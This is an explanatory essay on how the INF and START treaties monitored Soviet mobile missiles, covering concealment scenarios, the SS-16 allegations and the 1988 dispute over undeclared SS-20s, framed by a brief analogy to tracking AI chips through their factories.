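# Hidden mobile missiles, the design of INF and START monitoring, and whether chip factories offer a similar checkpoint for AI

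## Mobile missiles, two treaties and the problem of counting

A mobile missile is a ballistic missile carried on and launched from a road vehicle or a train, whereas older missiles sat in fixed underground silos. The Soviet Union built hundreds of mobile missiles from the late 1970s on, and American officials had to decide whether to sign treaties about weapons they might not be able to count. The two countries abolished a class of missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 (the INF Treaty) and limited the long-range missiles and bombers they kept in the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START). They relied on satellites for most of the monitoring under both treaties. Inspectors at a missile factory, serial numbers, and rules about where missiles could be located helped them track some of what the satellites missed.

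AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run advanced AI models, pose the same problem. Like mobile missiles, they are easy to move and hide, and they come from few factories. How far the missile experience applies to AI chips depends on what the treaties had to count and why it was hard to count.

### Why missiles went onto trucks

A missile silo doesn't move, so once an adversary's satellites have found it, military planners can aim a warhead at it years ahead. But to hit a missile on a truck, they need to know where the truck is at the time of the attack, and month-old satellite photographs are little help.

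The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research office of the US Congress, published *Verification Technologies* (1990) while START was still under negotiation. The report rated the Soviet ability to destroy America's fixed land-based missiles as already high, with or without a treaty, but considered mobile missiles extremely difficult to destroy. A side whose missiles can survive an attack also has less reason to fire them early in a crisis, and reducing the incentive to strike first was one of START's stated purposes. OTA listed American mobile missiles among the possible hedges against Soviet cheating, since hundreds of illicit extra warheads might still not be enough to threaten a robust mobile force. Negotiators therefore had reasons to want mobile missiles even though mobility made a miscount more likely, because it also made a miscount less dangerous.

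Counting had been simpler in the 1970s, when the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) limited launchers and left the missiles themselves uncounted. That worked well enough for silos, because a silo is large and does not move, and each one meant roughly one missile ready to fire. Submarines hide at sea, but they are built in conspicuous shipyards, and a large share of the Soviet ones were in port at any given time, where a satellite could count them and their launch tubes. Bombers need big assembly halls, long runways and guarded air bases, and they are hard to hide because of their size. An American B-1B is about 150 feet long.

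A mobile missile needs much less. It is kept in a launch canister, a sealed tube used to store, move and fire it. Because the canister is fairly self-sufficient, the launch site can be small and simple, and a spare missile in a warehouse is not far from being usable. The old rule of thumb that a launcher stands for a missile therefore fails. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* cites the treaty's data memorandum, in which the Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range ballistic missiles and 608 launchers for them as of November 1987. Counting one missile per launcher would have missed 218 missiles. Of the 826, 356 were non-deployed, meaning that they were not on or with an operational launcher but in places such as storage and repair sites.

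Sharper cameras would not have solved this, because a satellite photographs only what is in the open when it passes, and a missile truck can wait in a garage. Satellite images could already show objects 20 to 30 centimetres across, a Soviet general told the newspaper *Red Star* in 1989. American satellites also could not watch missile plants at all hours, and analysts found it hard to tell vehicles carrying treaty-limited missiles from other traffic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

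### The SS-20 and the SS-25

Two Soviet missiles run through the whole story, and they were similar enough to cause trouble. Both names are Western designations.

The SS-20 had two stages (rocket sections that burn one after the other) and carried three warheads that could strike separate targets. Its deployment began in 1977, according to *INF Treaty*, a reference page by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). It replaced older missiles with a single warhead each. Its range was about 5,000 kilometres. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the treaty, it could reach all of Western Europe from the western Soviet Union, and Alaska and most of Asia from bases in the east. The summary describes the missile as accurate and easy to conceal and redeploy. NATO responded in December 1979 by offering to negotiate and threatening to station 572 new American missiles, also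 mobile, in Western Europe if the talks failed.

The SS-25 followed in the mid-1980s. It had three stages and one warhead, and it also moved by road. Its range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, the treaties' threshold for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), so the INF Treaty did not cover it. Another ICBM, the SS-24, carried ten warheads and travelled by rail. At the start of 1990 the Soviet Union had 1,373 ICBMs, of which 240 were mobile. The United States considered two mobile ICBMs but never deployed one, so the task of counting hidden missiles at intercontinental range fell to the American side.

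So the treaties came to ban one road-mobile Soviet missile and permit another, and the same plant, at Votkinsk in Russia, assembled both.

### What INF banned and what START limited

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The two countries had three years to destroy the missiles, their launchers and their support equipment, and could not build or flight-test such missiles afterwards. By the end of May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. The ban did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and as Richter points out, it had no provisions for counting or dismantling the nuclear warheads, which each side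 removed before destroying the missiles. The treaty had no end date, but it ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew over a Russian cruise missile that it said violated the treaty.

START set ceilings on each side's long-range nuclear forces. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed it on 31 July 1991, and it was in force from 5 December 1994 to 5 December 2009, according to NTI's *START I*. Article II of the treaty (U.S. Department of State, 1991) gave each side seven years to come down to 1,600 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. These could count for no more than 6,000 warheads, with at most 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. The treaty named the SS-25 as an existing, permitted type. It also allowed each side no more than 250 non-deployed missiles of the mobile kinds, which limited the spares available for reloading launchers in a war or for suddenly and openly expanding the force.

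### One sighting or a full count

Checking a ban requires much less information than checking a ceiling. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20, so a single clear photograph of one on a Russian road in 1995 would have proved a breach, however many others there were. A photograph of an SS-25 that year would not have, because the SS-25 was legal. To show a breach of START's ceiling, the United States would have needed the total number of missiles, including those it could not see. It would also have needed to know their types, since 1,100 warheads could mean 1,100 SS-25s or 110 SS-24s.

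OTA also preferred a ban, strictly from the standpoint of monitoring, and for a more practical reason. Missiles need crews, garages, repair shops and exercises. If some missiles of a type are legal, the system that supports them can secretly support identical illegal ones. Under a ban, a cheater has to build a separate, secret system, and each part of it is something else a satellite or an informant could find. A ban also lowers the risk of "breakout", in which a country stops pretending to comply and adds its stored missiles to a working force, because there is no working force to add them to.

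The INF negotiators nearly had to design monitoring for a limit on missiles rather than a ban, which would have been harder. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on a ceiling of 100 intermediate-range warheads for each side, with none in Europe. The Soviet Union could then have kept 33 SS-20s in Asia, along with the bases and crews to run them, and anyone who saw an SS-20 there would have had to work out whether it was one of the 33. Gorbachev accepted a limit of zero in July 1987.

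Under a ban, a single sighting of a banned missile proves a violation. This advantage is real, but it has two weaknesses. First, a ban doesn't make a sighting likely. A satellite could not have seen a missile that went into a warehouse in 1987 and never came out, and whether such a missile would have been any use to its owner was sharply disputed in 1988. Second, one sighting is enough only if the observer can tell a banned missile from a legal one, and an SS-20 in its canister might go unnoticed among SS-25s. The INF negotiators saw this danger. According to the Congressional Research Service, they had launchers put on display partly to deter anyone from keeping banned missiles at the bases of permitted ones.

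OTA suggested that a treaty banning only some mobile missiles should start with those that carry several warheads. A country that wanted 100 extra warheads would have to hide ten SS-24s, which carry ten warheads each, or 100 SS-25s, which carry one, and 100 missiles are much harder to keep secret than ten. START did not ban either type.

### What satellites may see, and how much checking is enough

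In arms control, "national technical means" are the satellites and other sensors a state uses to monitor another from outside. A State Department definition from 1983 covers photographic satellites, aircraft with radars and optical systems, and radars and antennas at sea or on land that pick up signals from missile tests. States run these systems for ordinary intelligence whether or not a treaty exists, but a treaty can protect them from interference. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means, and not to conceal forces in ways that would impede them.

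START repeated the promise not to conceal, but exempted "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas". Mobile missiles are of little use if they cannot be hidden, so neither side was going to give up concealment, and the treaty had to count the missiles while they stayed hidden. This is the main reason START needed so much besides satellites. Even so, OTA saw on-site inspections as a supplement to national technical means, not a substitute for them.

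No amount of equipment could guarantee that every hidden missile would be found, and American officials did not require that. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration thought this too lax, because it believed the Soviet Union might break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily. It asked for "effective verification", which was meant to also catch lesser violations, for which the right response might be political. But the Congressional Research Service observes that the two standards looked much alike when officials had to defend an actual treaty. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, testified for the INF Treaty in 1988 that there was "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not field a militarily meaningful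 force without Washington seeing some sign of it. In this practical sense, effective verification means detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

OTA found broad agreement in both parties that a START regime had to meet at least this standard, but much less agreement on what would make a violation militarily significant. It also could not find an objective way to calculate how likely a given set of measures was to catch a given amount of cheating. Two senators could therefore accept the same standard, look at the same estimate of fifty hidden missiles and vote differently. Some critics argued that detection was irrelevant, because the United States would lack the forces or the will to respond to whatever it found.

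However, a government considering cheating does not know what the other side can see. OTA's analysts thought it was easier to worry a potential cheater than to make cheating impossible, which nobody knew how to do.

### From SALT II to the end of New START

- **June 1979:** The United States and the Soviet Union sign SALT II, which limits launchers and includes a simple exchange of numbers. It never enters into force.
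- **December 1987:** Reagan and Gorbachev sign the INF Treaty. Inspections begin the following year.
- **May 1991:** The two countries finish destroying their declared INF missiles.
- **July 1991:** Bush and Gorbachev sign START, which enters into force in December 1994.
- **May 2001:** The right to inspect under the INF Treaty runs out. From here on, satellites do the checking.
- **December 2009:** START expires, and American inspectors leave Votkinsk.
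- **February 2011:** New START enters into force, with lower limits and no monitoring at the factory gate.
- **August 2019:** The INF Treaty ends.
- **February 2021:** The United States and Russia extend New START by five years, to 5 February 2026, the last date in NTI's *New START Treaty*.
- **February 2026:** New START expires. The two countries have no bilateral limit on their long-range nuclear forces for the first time in decades, as Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, note. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agree to hold talks on nuclear risks, but their joint statement sets out no steps toward new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

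## The ways extra missiles could have been hidden

A stored missile is useful to its owner only if someone can fire it. That takes a launcher, a trained crew, a way to move the missile, and some reason to believe it will still fly after years in storage. First, though, someone has to build the missile, starting with the rocket motors. A concealment scenario is an account of how each of these steps, from production to use, would stay secret.

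An observer needs to notice only one step to catch a cheater. Soviet planners who wanted extra missiles would therefore have looked for ways to skip steps, or to rely on steps already carried out for forces that a treaty allowed.

### Which steps show

Extra missiles were probably hardest to detect in storage. *Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates to the President’s Assistant* gave the White House an analysis of how the Soviet Union might cheat on a proposed treaty eliminating all ballistic missiles by 1996. Intelligence analysts had "low or very low confidence" that they could find missiles stored at undeclared places, even with fairly comprehensive inspections. Of nine kinds of cheating during the years of reduction, they ranked stockpiling extra mobile missiles and launchers as the hardest to monitor, followed by deploying extra mobile missiles. They ranked testing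 new weapons as the easiest.

Outsiders can learn a little more by watching a factory. Lowenthal (1982), in *The START Proposal*, a paper for the US Congress, noted that they can detect deliveries of raw materials and changes of shift, but cannot tell what a plant makes until the product comes out, unless they have someone inside. Satellites can sometimes spot missiles in transit. *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary*, a CIA review of satellite photographs, reported a trailer for SS-20 canisters lined up with a missile railcar at a rail-to-road transfer point. It also identified parts of two SS-20 regiments in the largest field exercise its analysts had seen.

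Flight tests are the hardest step to hide, because a rocket in flight gives off heat and radio signals that differ from type to type. In the Los Angeles Times' *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say*, an American official said the Soviet Union had seven million square miles in which to store missiles, "but they can't hide a missile flight test." Lowenthal cites testimony that a new missile needs 20 to 30 tests before its owner can rely on it. A cheater would therefore almost certainly have stuck to a type it had already tested.

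### Six scenarios

The simplest way to hide missiles was to leave existing ones out of the declaration. This would have required only a warehouse and, eventually, launchers and crews, with no need for new motors, a factory or immediate tests. Gates's analysts thought the Soviet Union could store up to several hundred missiles this way without much risk, and estimates of hidden SS-20s became a central point of dispute over the INF Treaty.

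A false starting figure would do even more damage to a treaty that only reduced forces. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, imagined that the Soviet Union had 800 SS-20 launchers while the West believed it had 440. After an agreed cut by half, 220 declared launchers would remain, along with the 360 hidden ones, which makes 580. (Dewey gives 400, which assumes that the cheater would also halve what it was hiding.)

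As hidden missiles age without flight tests, their owner gradually becomes less sure that they work, and crews have few chances to train in secret. Gates's analysts thought the owner could partly get around this by using tests of space rockets or defensive missiles as cover.

An undeclared plant could replace aging missiles with new ones, but it would need a whole production chain. Dewey argued that the building could be small and pass for ordinary industry, such as a car factory. Dewey also pointed to the large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence missed for about 18 months because nobody knew to look for it. A missile plant, however, needs a steady supply of rocket motors, and the finished missiles have to leave the plant. Lowenthal raised the possibility of building missiles close to the launch sites, which would eliminate most of the journey.

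A canister swap would make more use of the legal missile force. Since SS-20s and SS-25s both left Votkinsk in sealed canisters, a banned SS-20 inside an SS-25 canister could travel on the usual railway to an SS-25 base and sit in an SS-25 garage. Joseph Douglass, a national security consultant, raised this possibility in Reason's *Trust But Verify* while the INF Treaty was before the Senate, and added that the garages for the two missiles differed in length by only three metres. The cheater would still need a supply of SS-20s, and launchers and crews able to fire them. The best time to catch the swap is when the canister leaves the factory, which is why American inspectors there won the right to look inside some canisters.

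The motive for hiding extra missiles is less clear. Kenneth Adelman, the outgoing head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could legally aim longer-range missiles at the same European targets. This was a good reason to doubt that it would cheat in 1987, when no treaty in force limited the SS-25, a mobile ICBM, but a weaker one after START limited the number of warheads on mobile ICBMs.

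With hidden spares, legal launchers could have fired more missiles than the treaties counted. According to Missilery.info, a website on Soviet rocketry, a gas charge threw an earlier mobile ICBM, the SS-16, out of its canister, and its engine lit only in the air, so the launcher survived to fire again. Dewey reports estimates of one to five spare missiles per SS-20 launcher. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict*, a National Intelligence Estimate from the mid-1980s, predicted that mobile ICBMs would make it easier for the Soviet Union to use its reserve missiles. To use hidden spares, the Soviet Union would have needed storage within reach of the launchers, vehicles to carry and load the missiles, and crews who had practised reloading. The vehicles would have been a clue, since a CIA imagery report lists the resupply vehicle as unique to the SS-16 and SS-20 systems. The spares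 would have mattered only if the launchers survived and the war continued after the first salvo.

Complete extra launchers would add to the first salvo. A cheater could attach them to legal regiments and let them share garages, instructors and exercises. Satellites rarely see all of a mobile force at once, so an analyst who counts nine launchers in a forest cannot be sure that they are the nine from the nearest base. Dewey notes that in 1986 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff described 36 SS-20 launchers as "currently unlocated". The extra launchers would be easiest to detect if the whole unit had to appear in the open at once.

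Gates's analysts thought they might detect some of the activity of a hidden force of 100 to 200 road-mobile launchers but would struggle to say with confidence that it was illegal. For missiles on trains, they suggested planning for about 50 hidden launchers, because 10 would be hard to detect and 100 probably would not be. These figures assumed a total ban, which is easier to monitor than a numerical limit.

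An owner could also keep missiles on an ally's soil, away from the places it had declared. This suits shorter-range missiles, which have to be near their targets. The missiles have to cross a border, the ally has to provide storage, and somebody has to train or station crews there. Dewey complained that in talks on conventional forces Moscow had insisted on total control of access to its allies' territory. The ally's government also has to keep the secret. In 1990, SS-23s, which the INF Treaty banned, were revealed to be in Eastern Europe.

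| Scenario | What past production or legal forces supply | What the cheater still has to do in secret | Most visible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared stock | Motors, assembly, earlier flight tests | Store the missiles; provide launchers and crews | Taking missiles out for training or a test flight |
| Undeclared plant | A tested design | Obtain motors; assemble, move and store missiles; provide launchers and crews | Motors going in and missiles coming out |
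| Canister swap | Factory, transport, bases, garages | Build or keep banned missiles; provide launchers and crews able to fire them | The canister leaving the factory |
| Reload missiles | Launchers and their crews | Obtain spares; store them near the launchers; practise reloading | Resupply vehicles and reloading drills |
| Extra launchers | Bases, instructors, exercises | Build launchers; obtain missiles; train more crews | The whole unit in the open at once |
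| Missiles on an ally's soil | Motors, assembly, earlier flight tests | Move missiles and launchers abroad; store them; train or station crews | The border crossing |

The scenarios overlap because reload missiles and extra launchers both need missiles from an undeclared stock, an undeclared plant or a legal plant whose output nobody counts. Monitoring a factory therefore makes several of the scenarios in the table much harder to carry out, but it does nothing about missiles that left the factory before monitoring began.

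The third column leaves out flight tests because a proven missile does not need one straight away, though they matter more with time. Adelman put the chance of detecting cheating at 50 percent after three years of the INF Treaty and perhaps 90 percent in its last years. Gates's analysts agreed that the chance would grow with the size of the force and how long it stayed deployed, but said they were uncertain how to assess the actual likelihood.

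### What SALT left uncounted

These fears had much to do with SALT's practice of counting launchers, which Lowenthal attributes partly to what the United States could monitor. Nobody outside a silo could see how many warheads its missile carried, and the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors look.

SALT II dealt with this through counting rules. It counted each missile of a type that could carry several warheads as carrying the largest number that type had carried in any test. It also counted every launcher of a type that a side had developed and tested for firing an ICBM, except those for tests and training, according to the treaty text reproduced by the National Academies.

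No rule limited the total number of missiles. SALT II barred each side from storing more missiles at launch sites than normal deployment required, which meant one per launcher. It also banned systems for "rapid reload" but, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* points out, did not define the term. American officials informally took it to mean reloading in under 24 hours. A spare missile in a distant warehouse was legal, and neither side had to report it.

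So the United States had no agreed figure for how many missiles the Soviet Union owned, and private estimates could be very large. In *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*, a speech to the Senate with documents attached, McClure (1984) accused the Soviet Union of keeping "about 1,300 to several thousand" old ICBMs to reload silos or to launch covertly from elsewhere. Such a wide range suggests that the evidence was weak. The United States had also kept some of its own old missiles in storage.

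Lowenthal saw that deep reductions would make such uncertainty more dangerous, because as the legal forces shrank, fewer hidden missiles would be enough to upset the balance. Some analysts had argued that any cheating small enough to escape notice would be too small to matter, but their argument depended on both sides having very large forces.

### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

The most specific charge of hidden mobile missiles concerned the SS-16, which the Soviet Union had tested at Plesetsk, a missile range in northern Russia. The SS-16 had three stages, and the SS-20 was based on the first two. American negotiators worried that in a crisis the Soviet Union could add a third stage to its SS-20s and turn them into ICBMs. In SALT II, the Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

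In February 1984 Senator McClure listed the "covert deployment of 100 to 200 SS-16 mobile ICBMs" at Plesetsk among Soviet violations. That number was McClure's, and Reagan's report to Congress, which the senator had printed alongside his list, said only that the Soviet Union had "probably violated" the ban on deployment. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) repeated that finding but called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous".

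The evidence was also indirect. CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* (1982) recorded "priority snow removal" at SS-16 positions at Plesetsk. Cleared snow suggests that someone wants to keep a site usable, but it does not show whether a missile there is ready to fire.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) argued against the allegation. It estimated that 40 to 200 SS-16s, probably nearer 40, were left over from the test programme and stored in a warehouse at Plesetsk, with a few mobile launchers nearby. The missile had not flown since 1975, and its third stage had failed repeatedly. Officials had doubted the charge before the administration adopted it. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, said in 1982 that a claim of deployment "goes beyond the evidence available to us", and in 1983 the Defense Department told McClure that it did not believe mobile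 SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk.

Much of this was a dispute about what counts as deployment. According to the Federation, the administration complained that crews could quickly take the missiles out of the warehouse and load them. Whether a missile next to a launcher counts as deployed or stored depends on the definition, so a better photograph would not have settled the dispute.

Later accounts based on Russian sources suggest that the suspicion was largely right but McClure's number was too high. According to Missilery.info, the first two SS-16 regiments went on combat duty at Plesetsk on 21 February 1976, there were eventually seven regiments, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missile from duty in 1986. The page seems to give each regiment six launchers, for a total of 42. *Temp-2S, 15Ž42, RS-14, SS-16 Sinner*, a reference page that cites a 2001 book by Pavel Podvig and Oleg Bukharin,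 gives the same starting date but adds that the missile never formally entered service. Neither page is a strong source, and Missilery.info's passage on testing describes an unrelated anti-aircraft system. Still, 42 launchers is close to the roughly 50 missiles in Gates's paper. If these accounts are right, the Federation and the Pentagon were wrong to think the missiles were not operational.

American intelligence never resolved the question, even though it was watching a known test range and knew which missile to look for. By the autumn of 1985, the administration had not decided whether to raise the SS-16 again in the commission where the two countries discussed compliance, according to CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985). The official who forwarded the paper described the executive branch as "highly fractured" over its plans for the session.

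### Arguing from what nobody had seen

Some critics went further and treated the lack of evidence as a reason for suspicion. "We have never seen an SS-20," Douglass wrote. Satellite images showed canisters and garages, and analysts assumed there were missiles inside. On this view, the garages might be dummies, the SS-20 might be an ICBM in disguise, or the real missiles might be somewhere else. McClure made a similar point by quoting Winston Churchill, who said that Germany had built 26,000-ton warships instead of the permitted 10,000-ton ones, and that the British Admiralty was "utterly unable to penetrate" the concealment.

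Successful concealment leaves little evidence, so finding nothing is reassuring only if the search was likely to find something. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a hidden force exists. If a search would find such a force one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 18 percent. If it would find the force nine times in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2 percent. Looking for stored missiles was much like the first search, and watching for flight tests was closer to the second.

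It is hard to think of a photograph that would have counted against Douglass's version of the argument, however thorough the search. Under this version, garages that looked alike from space were suspicious because a mobile missile should be hidden. If the Soviet Union dismantled some garages, nobody knew where the missiles had gone, or whether there had been any.

Treaties can't be judged by whether they relieve a fear that no observation could reduce, because every treaty would fail that test, however many inspectors it provided. Douglass also worried that treaties would shrink American forces while Soviet forces improved, but weighing that danger requires an estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union could hide and what it could do with them. Specialists had already given up on certainty. Lowenthal notes that they avoided even the word "verifiability" because it implied a capability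 nobody could attain. The Federation added that anyone can find suspicious activity under a complicated treaty, and that losing the treaties would do more harm than anything alleged.

Concealment scenarios gave the two sides something more definite to argue about. Reagan's directive of February 1985 called for assessments of American proposals to take account of "Soviet cheating scenarios". Gates's analysts first asked what a hidden force would be for, such as destroying American command posts or bomber airfields, and then how many missiles that would take and whether that many would be detected. They conceded that they had too little analysis to state firm levels of confidence.

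Adelman, too, considered what the missiles were for. He argued that the Soviet Union had deployed its medium-range missiles mainly to intimidate Western Europe, and that hidden ones would intimidate nobody, "like a lion in the next room you don't know about." His argument does not apply to the force that Gates's analysts had in mind, which would be most useful if nobody knew about it until the day of the attack.

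## The 1988 dispute over undeclared missiles

The Senate opened hearings on the INF Treaty in January 1988, and the treaty's opponents soon challenged the Soviet Union's declared total of 650 SS-20s. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who led the opposition, called that count "absurdly low", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Paper Fuels Debate on Arms Pact*, and alleged that Moscow was hiding 165 to 300 more. With three warheads each, 300 hidden SS-20s would carry 900 warheads, compared with 572 on all the new missiles NATO had planned for Europe.

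At one hearing, Helms had an aide hand Secretary of State George Shultz a document stamped "Top Secret", which Shultz declined to open in front of the television cameras. Helms also had a letter from William Webster, the Director of Central Intelligence, confirming that the material was substantially accurate. But Webster also warned, as quoted in the newspaper report *Ratifications of I.N.F. pact begin*, that the data alone were not enough to judge how well the United States could monitor the whole treaty.

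### One count of launchers, several counts of missiles

Most of the competing figures come from newspaper clippings in a declassified file, CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). According to the New York City Tribune, the CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau had estimated 550 to 600 SS-20s in 1987, were embarrassed when the Soviets declared 650, and raised their estimate to 700. A draft National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint view of the American intelligence agencies, put the number at 950. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) estimated 1,000 to 1,200, and some estimates went as high as 2,250.

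Analysts reached the higher numbers by counting launchers, whose bases satellites could photograph, and multiplying by the number of missiles they thought each launcher had. The launcher count was much more certain than the number of missiles per launcher. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), a staff history prepared for the Senate, gives at least 396 SS-20 launchers at operational bases in January 1985. It mentions additional launchers and missiles that the Soviet Union could call on in a crisis, but does not include an estimate of how many.

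By 1988 the administration counted 441 deployed SS-20s, one per launcher. The Pentagon had long maintained that each launcher had at least one reload for a second shot, which doubles the total to 882. Armies also store replacements for damaged missiles, and adding 200 to 300 of those gives roughly DIA's figure. The estimate of 2,250 assumed four reloads per launcher.

| Missiles assumed for 441 deployed launchers | Total | Closest figure in the dispute |
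|---|---|---|
| About one and a half each | 650 | The Soviet declaration |
| Two each | 882 | The Pentagon's minimum for missiles in the field |
| Two each, plus 200 to 300 in storage | 1,082 to 1,182 | DIA's 1,000 to 1,200 |
| Five each | 2,205 | The highest estimate, 2,250 |

So the dispute was largely about how many missiles the Soviets kept for each launcher. Helms's estimate of 165 to 300 hidden missiles works out to only 0.4 to 0.7 of a missile for each of the 441 launchers, and no satellite could measure the ratio that finely. Helms acknowledged in a memorandum to other senators that the figure of 2,250 was derived, though he thought the assumptions behind it were reasonable.

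Politics affected the estimates too. The Tribune pointed out that the administration, which had earlier stressed the SS-20's ability to reload and fire again, was now accepting a Soviet figure that left about one spare missile for every two launchers. It also reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked DIA's director, Leonard Perroots, to lower the agency's estimate, and that Perroots had refused because no new intelligence justified a change.

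The Tribune relied on unnamed sources and was hostile to the treaty. The Christian Science Monitor, in another clipping from the same CIA file, also traced Helms's charge to a past DIA estimate and reported that the CIA's estimate was lower. There is therefore stronger evidence for the split between the agencies than for the exact numbers. Helms's upper figure of 300 matches the gap between the Soviet declaration and the draft national estimate, whereas DIA's reported range implies a gap of 350 to 550.

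### What the closed hearings left on record

Better evidence than the clippings certainly existed. The CIA prepared a file called *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988) for a Senate hearing that February. The title suggests that it estimated the number of missiles from how many the factory had built, but the agency withheld the three pages after the cover when it released the file in 2012.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the treaty mostly in secret. Its *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence* (1989) describes 15 closed hearings, more than 250 intelligence documents and a classified report of 350 pages. Defense Department witnesses testified about how much cheating would be militarily significant, but the public account doesn't give their answer. The committee got the administration to commit to paying for more intelligence collection, which suggests that senators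 thought the existing satellites and sensors needed supplementing.

The clearest official statement about hidden stocks came four years later and concerned the long-range missiles covered by START. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the Start Treaty* (1992) quotes the Director of Central Intelligence as saying that "we can neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for non-deployed missiles. He did judge that the Soviet Union had not run a large-scale programme to store several hundred or more undeclared missiles. If American intelligence could estimate the SS-20 stock about as precisely in 1988, it had some reason to doubt that 500 missiles were hidden, but much less reason to doubt that 100 were.

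### Would a hidden force have been any use?

Paul Nitze had set out the administration's answer in a speech at the National Press Club a week after the signing. He conceded that the Soviet Union might be able to hide a missile. Only a right to inspect any place at any time, with no refusals, would offer hope of preventing that, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. But Nitze argued that American intelligence would be able to detect it if the Soviet Union tested hidden missiles, trained troops to operate them or kept up the bases to support them. Without testing, training and bases, the Soviet Union "could not maintain a militarily significant capability."

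The premise about testing was the strongest, because flight tests are hard to hide. Michael Krepon, a verification specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times that he had low confidence in the inventory count, high confidence in detecting missile tests and moderate confidence in the treaty overall. Carlucci gave senators much the same answer as Nitze, that the Soviet Union could not test missiles from a hidden cache, so the missiles would quickly lose their military value.

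It is less clear how quickly this would happen. The SS-20 had been in service for a decade, and the treaty let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them during the first six months. So just before flight tests had to stop, Soviet engineers could legally check how well their existing missiles worked. The treaty banned encoding the radio data from these launches, to stop either side from testing a new missile under the guise of destroying an old one, but the launches remained just as useful for judging old missiles in storage.

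Crews could have trained in secret more easily than Nitze acknowledged, because the Soviet Union still had the SS-25. Its first stage was very similar to the SS-20's, as Soviet negotiators had told the Americans. SS-25 crews practised moving a launcher into the field, preparing a canister and receiving launch orders, and much of this training would probably have applied to the SS-20. Satellite photographs of the exercises would not have revealed a violation, because the SS-25 was legal.

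The Tribune reported that between 1984 and 1987, longer SS-25 garages replaced the SS-20 garages at two Soviet bases, and 36 SS-20s dropped out of sight. American analysts concluded that the bases had switched to SS-25s, but the newspaper suggested that the SS-20s might still be there, hidden inside the longer SS-25 canisters and garages.

However, SS-25 crews could not learn everything about the SS-20 by training on their own missile. The SS-20 had one stage fewer and released three warheads at separate targets, so someone would still have needed to learn to prepare and aim it. The United States could also require the Soviet Union to open the garages at SS-25 bases and show what was inside.

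American intelligence was good at finding ordinary SS-20 bases. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recorded that the Soviet Union started more than ten new ones in the year after it walked out of the talks in November 1983, the most in any year since deployment began. But a government hiding missiles would avoid building another recognisable base and could store the canisters in a warehouse instead.

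Launchers are a bigger problem for Helms's case. The high estimates were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union had reload missiles, but it had to destroy its launchers too. It could not have fired several hundred leftover reloads unless it had also hidden launchers or found a way to use those of the SS-25. In December 1987 the Los Angeles Times reported estimates of up to 300 hidden missiles and as many launchers, but the assumption about reloads gives no reason to think that launchers were hidden too.

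Hidden missiles might still have been militarily significant even if they could not be tested and their crews could not train. Nitze was talking about maintaining a capability, but missiles kept for a single surprise attack have to work only once. If the Soviet Union had hidden 300 SS-20s, with launchers, and half of the missiles had failed when fired, the other 150 would still have delivered 450 warheads, three each.

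But Soviet planners would not have known in advance that half would work. Suppose they wanted at least a 90 percent chance of hitting an airfield. Leaving accuracy aside, they would need only one warhead if the missiles worked nine times in ten. If the missiles worked half the time, they would need warheads from four different missiles, which would give about a 94 percent chance. So 900 warheads could cover 900 targets or only 225, and without flight tests the planners could not tell which. A shared fault, such as propellant that cracks with age, might also disable most of the stock at once. Nitze's argument is therefore fairly strong when applied to a carefully planned first strike, but weaker when applied to a reserve for a long war, in which any missile that still flew would be useful.

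It is also hard to say when cheating becomes militarily significant. In the same speech, Nitze said that NATO would keep about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty, so 900 hidden Soviet warheads would have been a sizeable addition without overturning the balance. When senators asked the same question about START in 1992, the Joint Chiefs of Staff declined to say how many hidden missiles would matter and replied that there was little military incentive to cheat. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence would have preferred the Chiefs to name the types and levels of cheating that mattered, ideally before intelligence analysts published their scenarios. Without a threshold set in advance, officials could call almost any violation insignificant.

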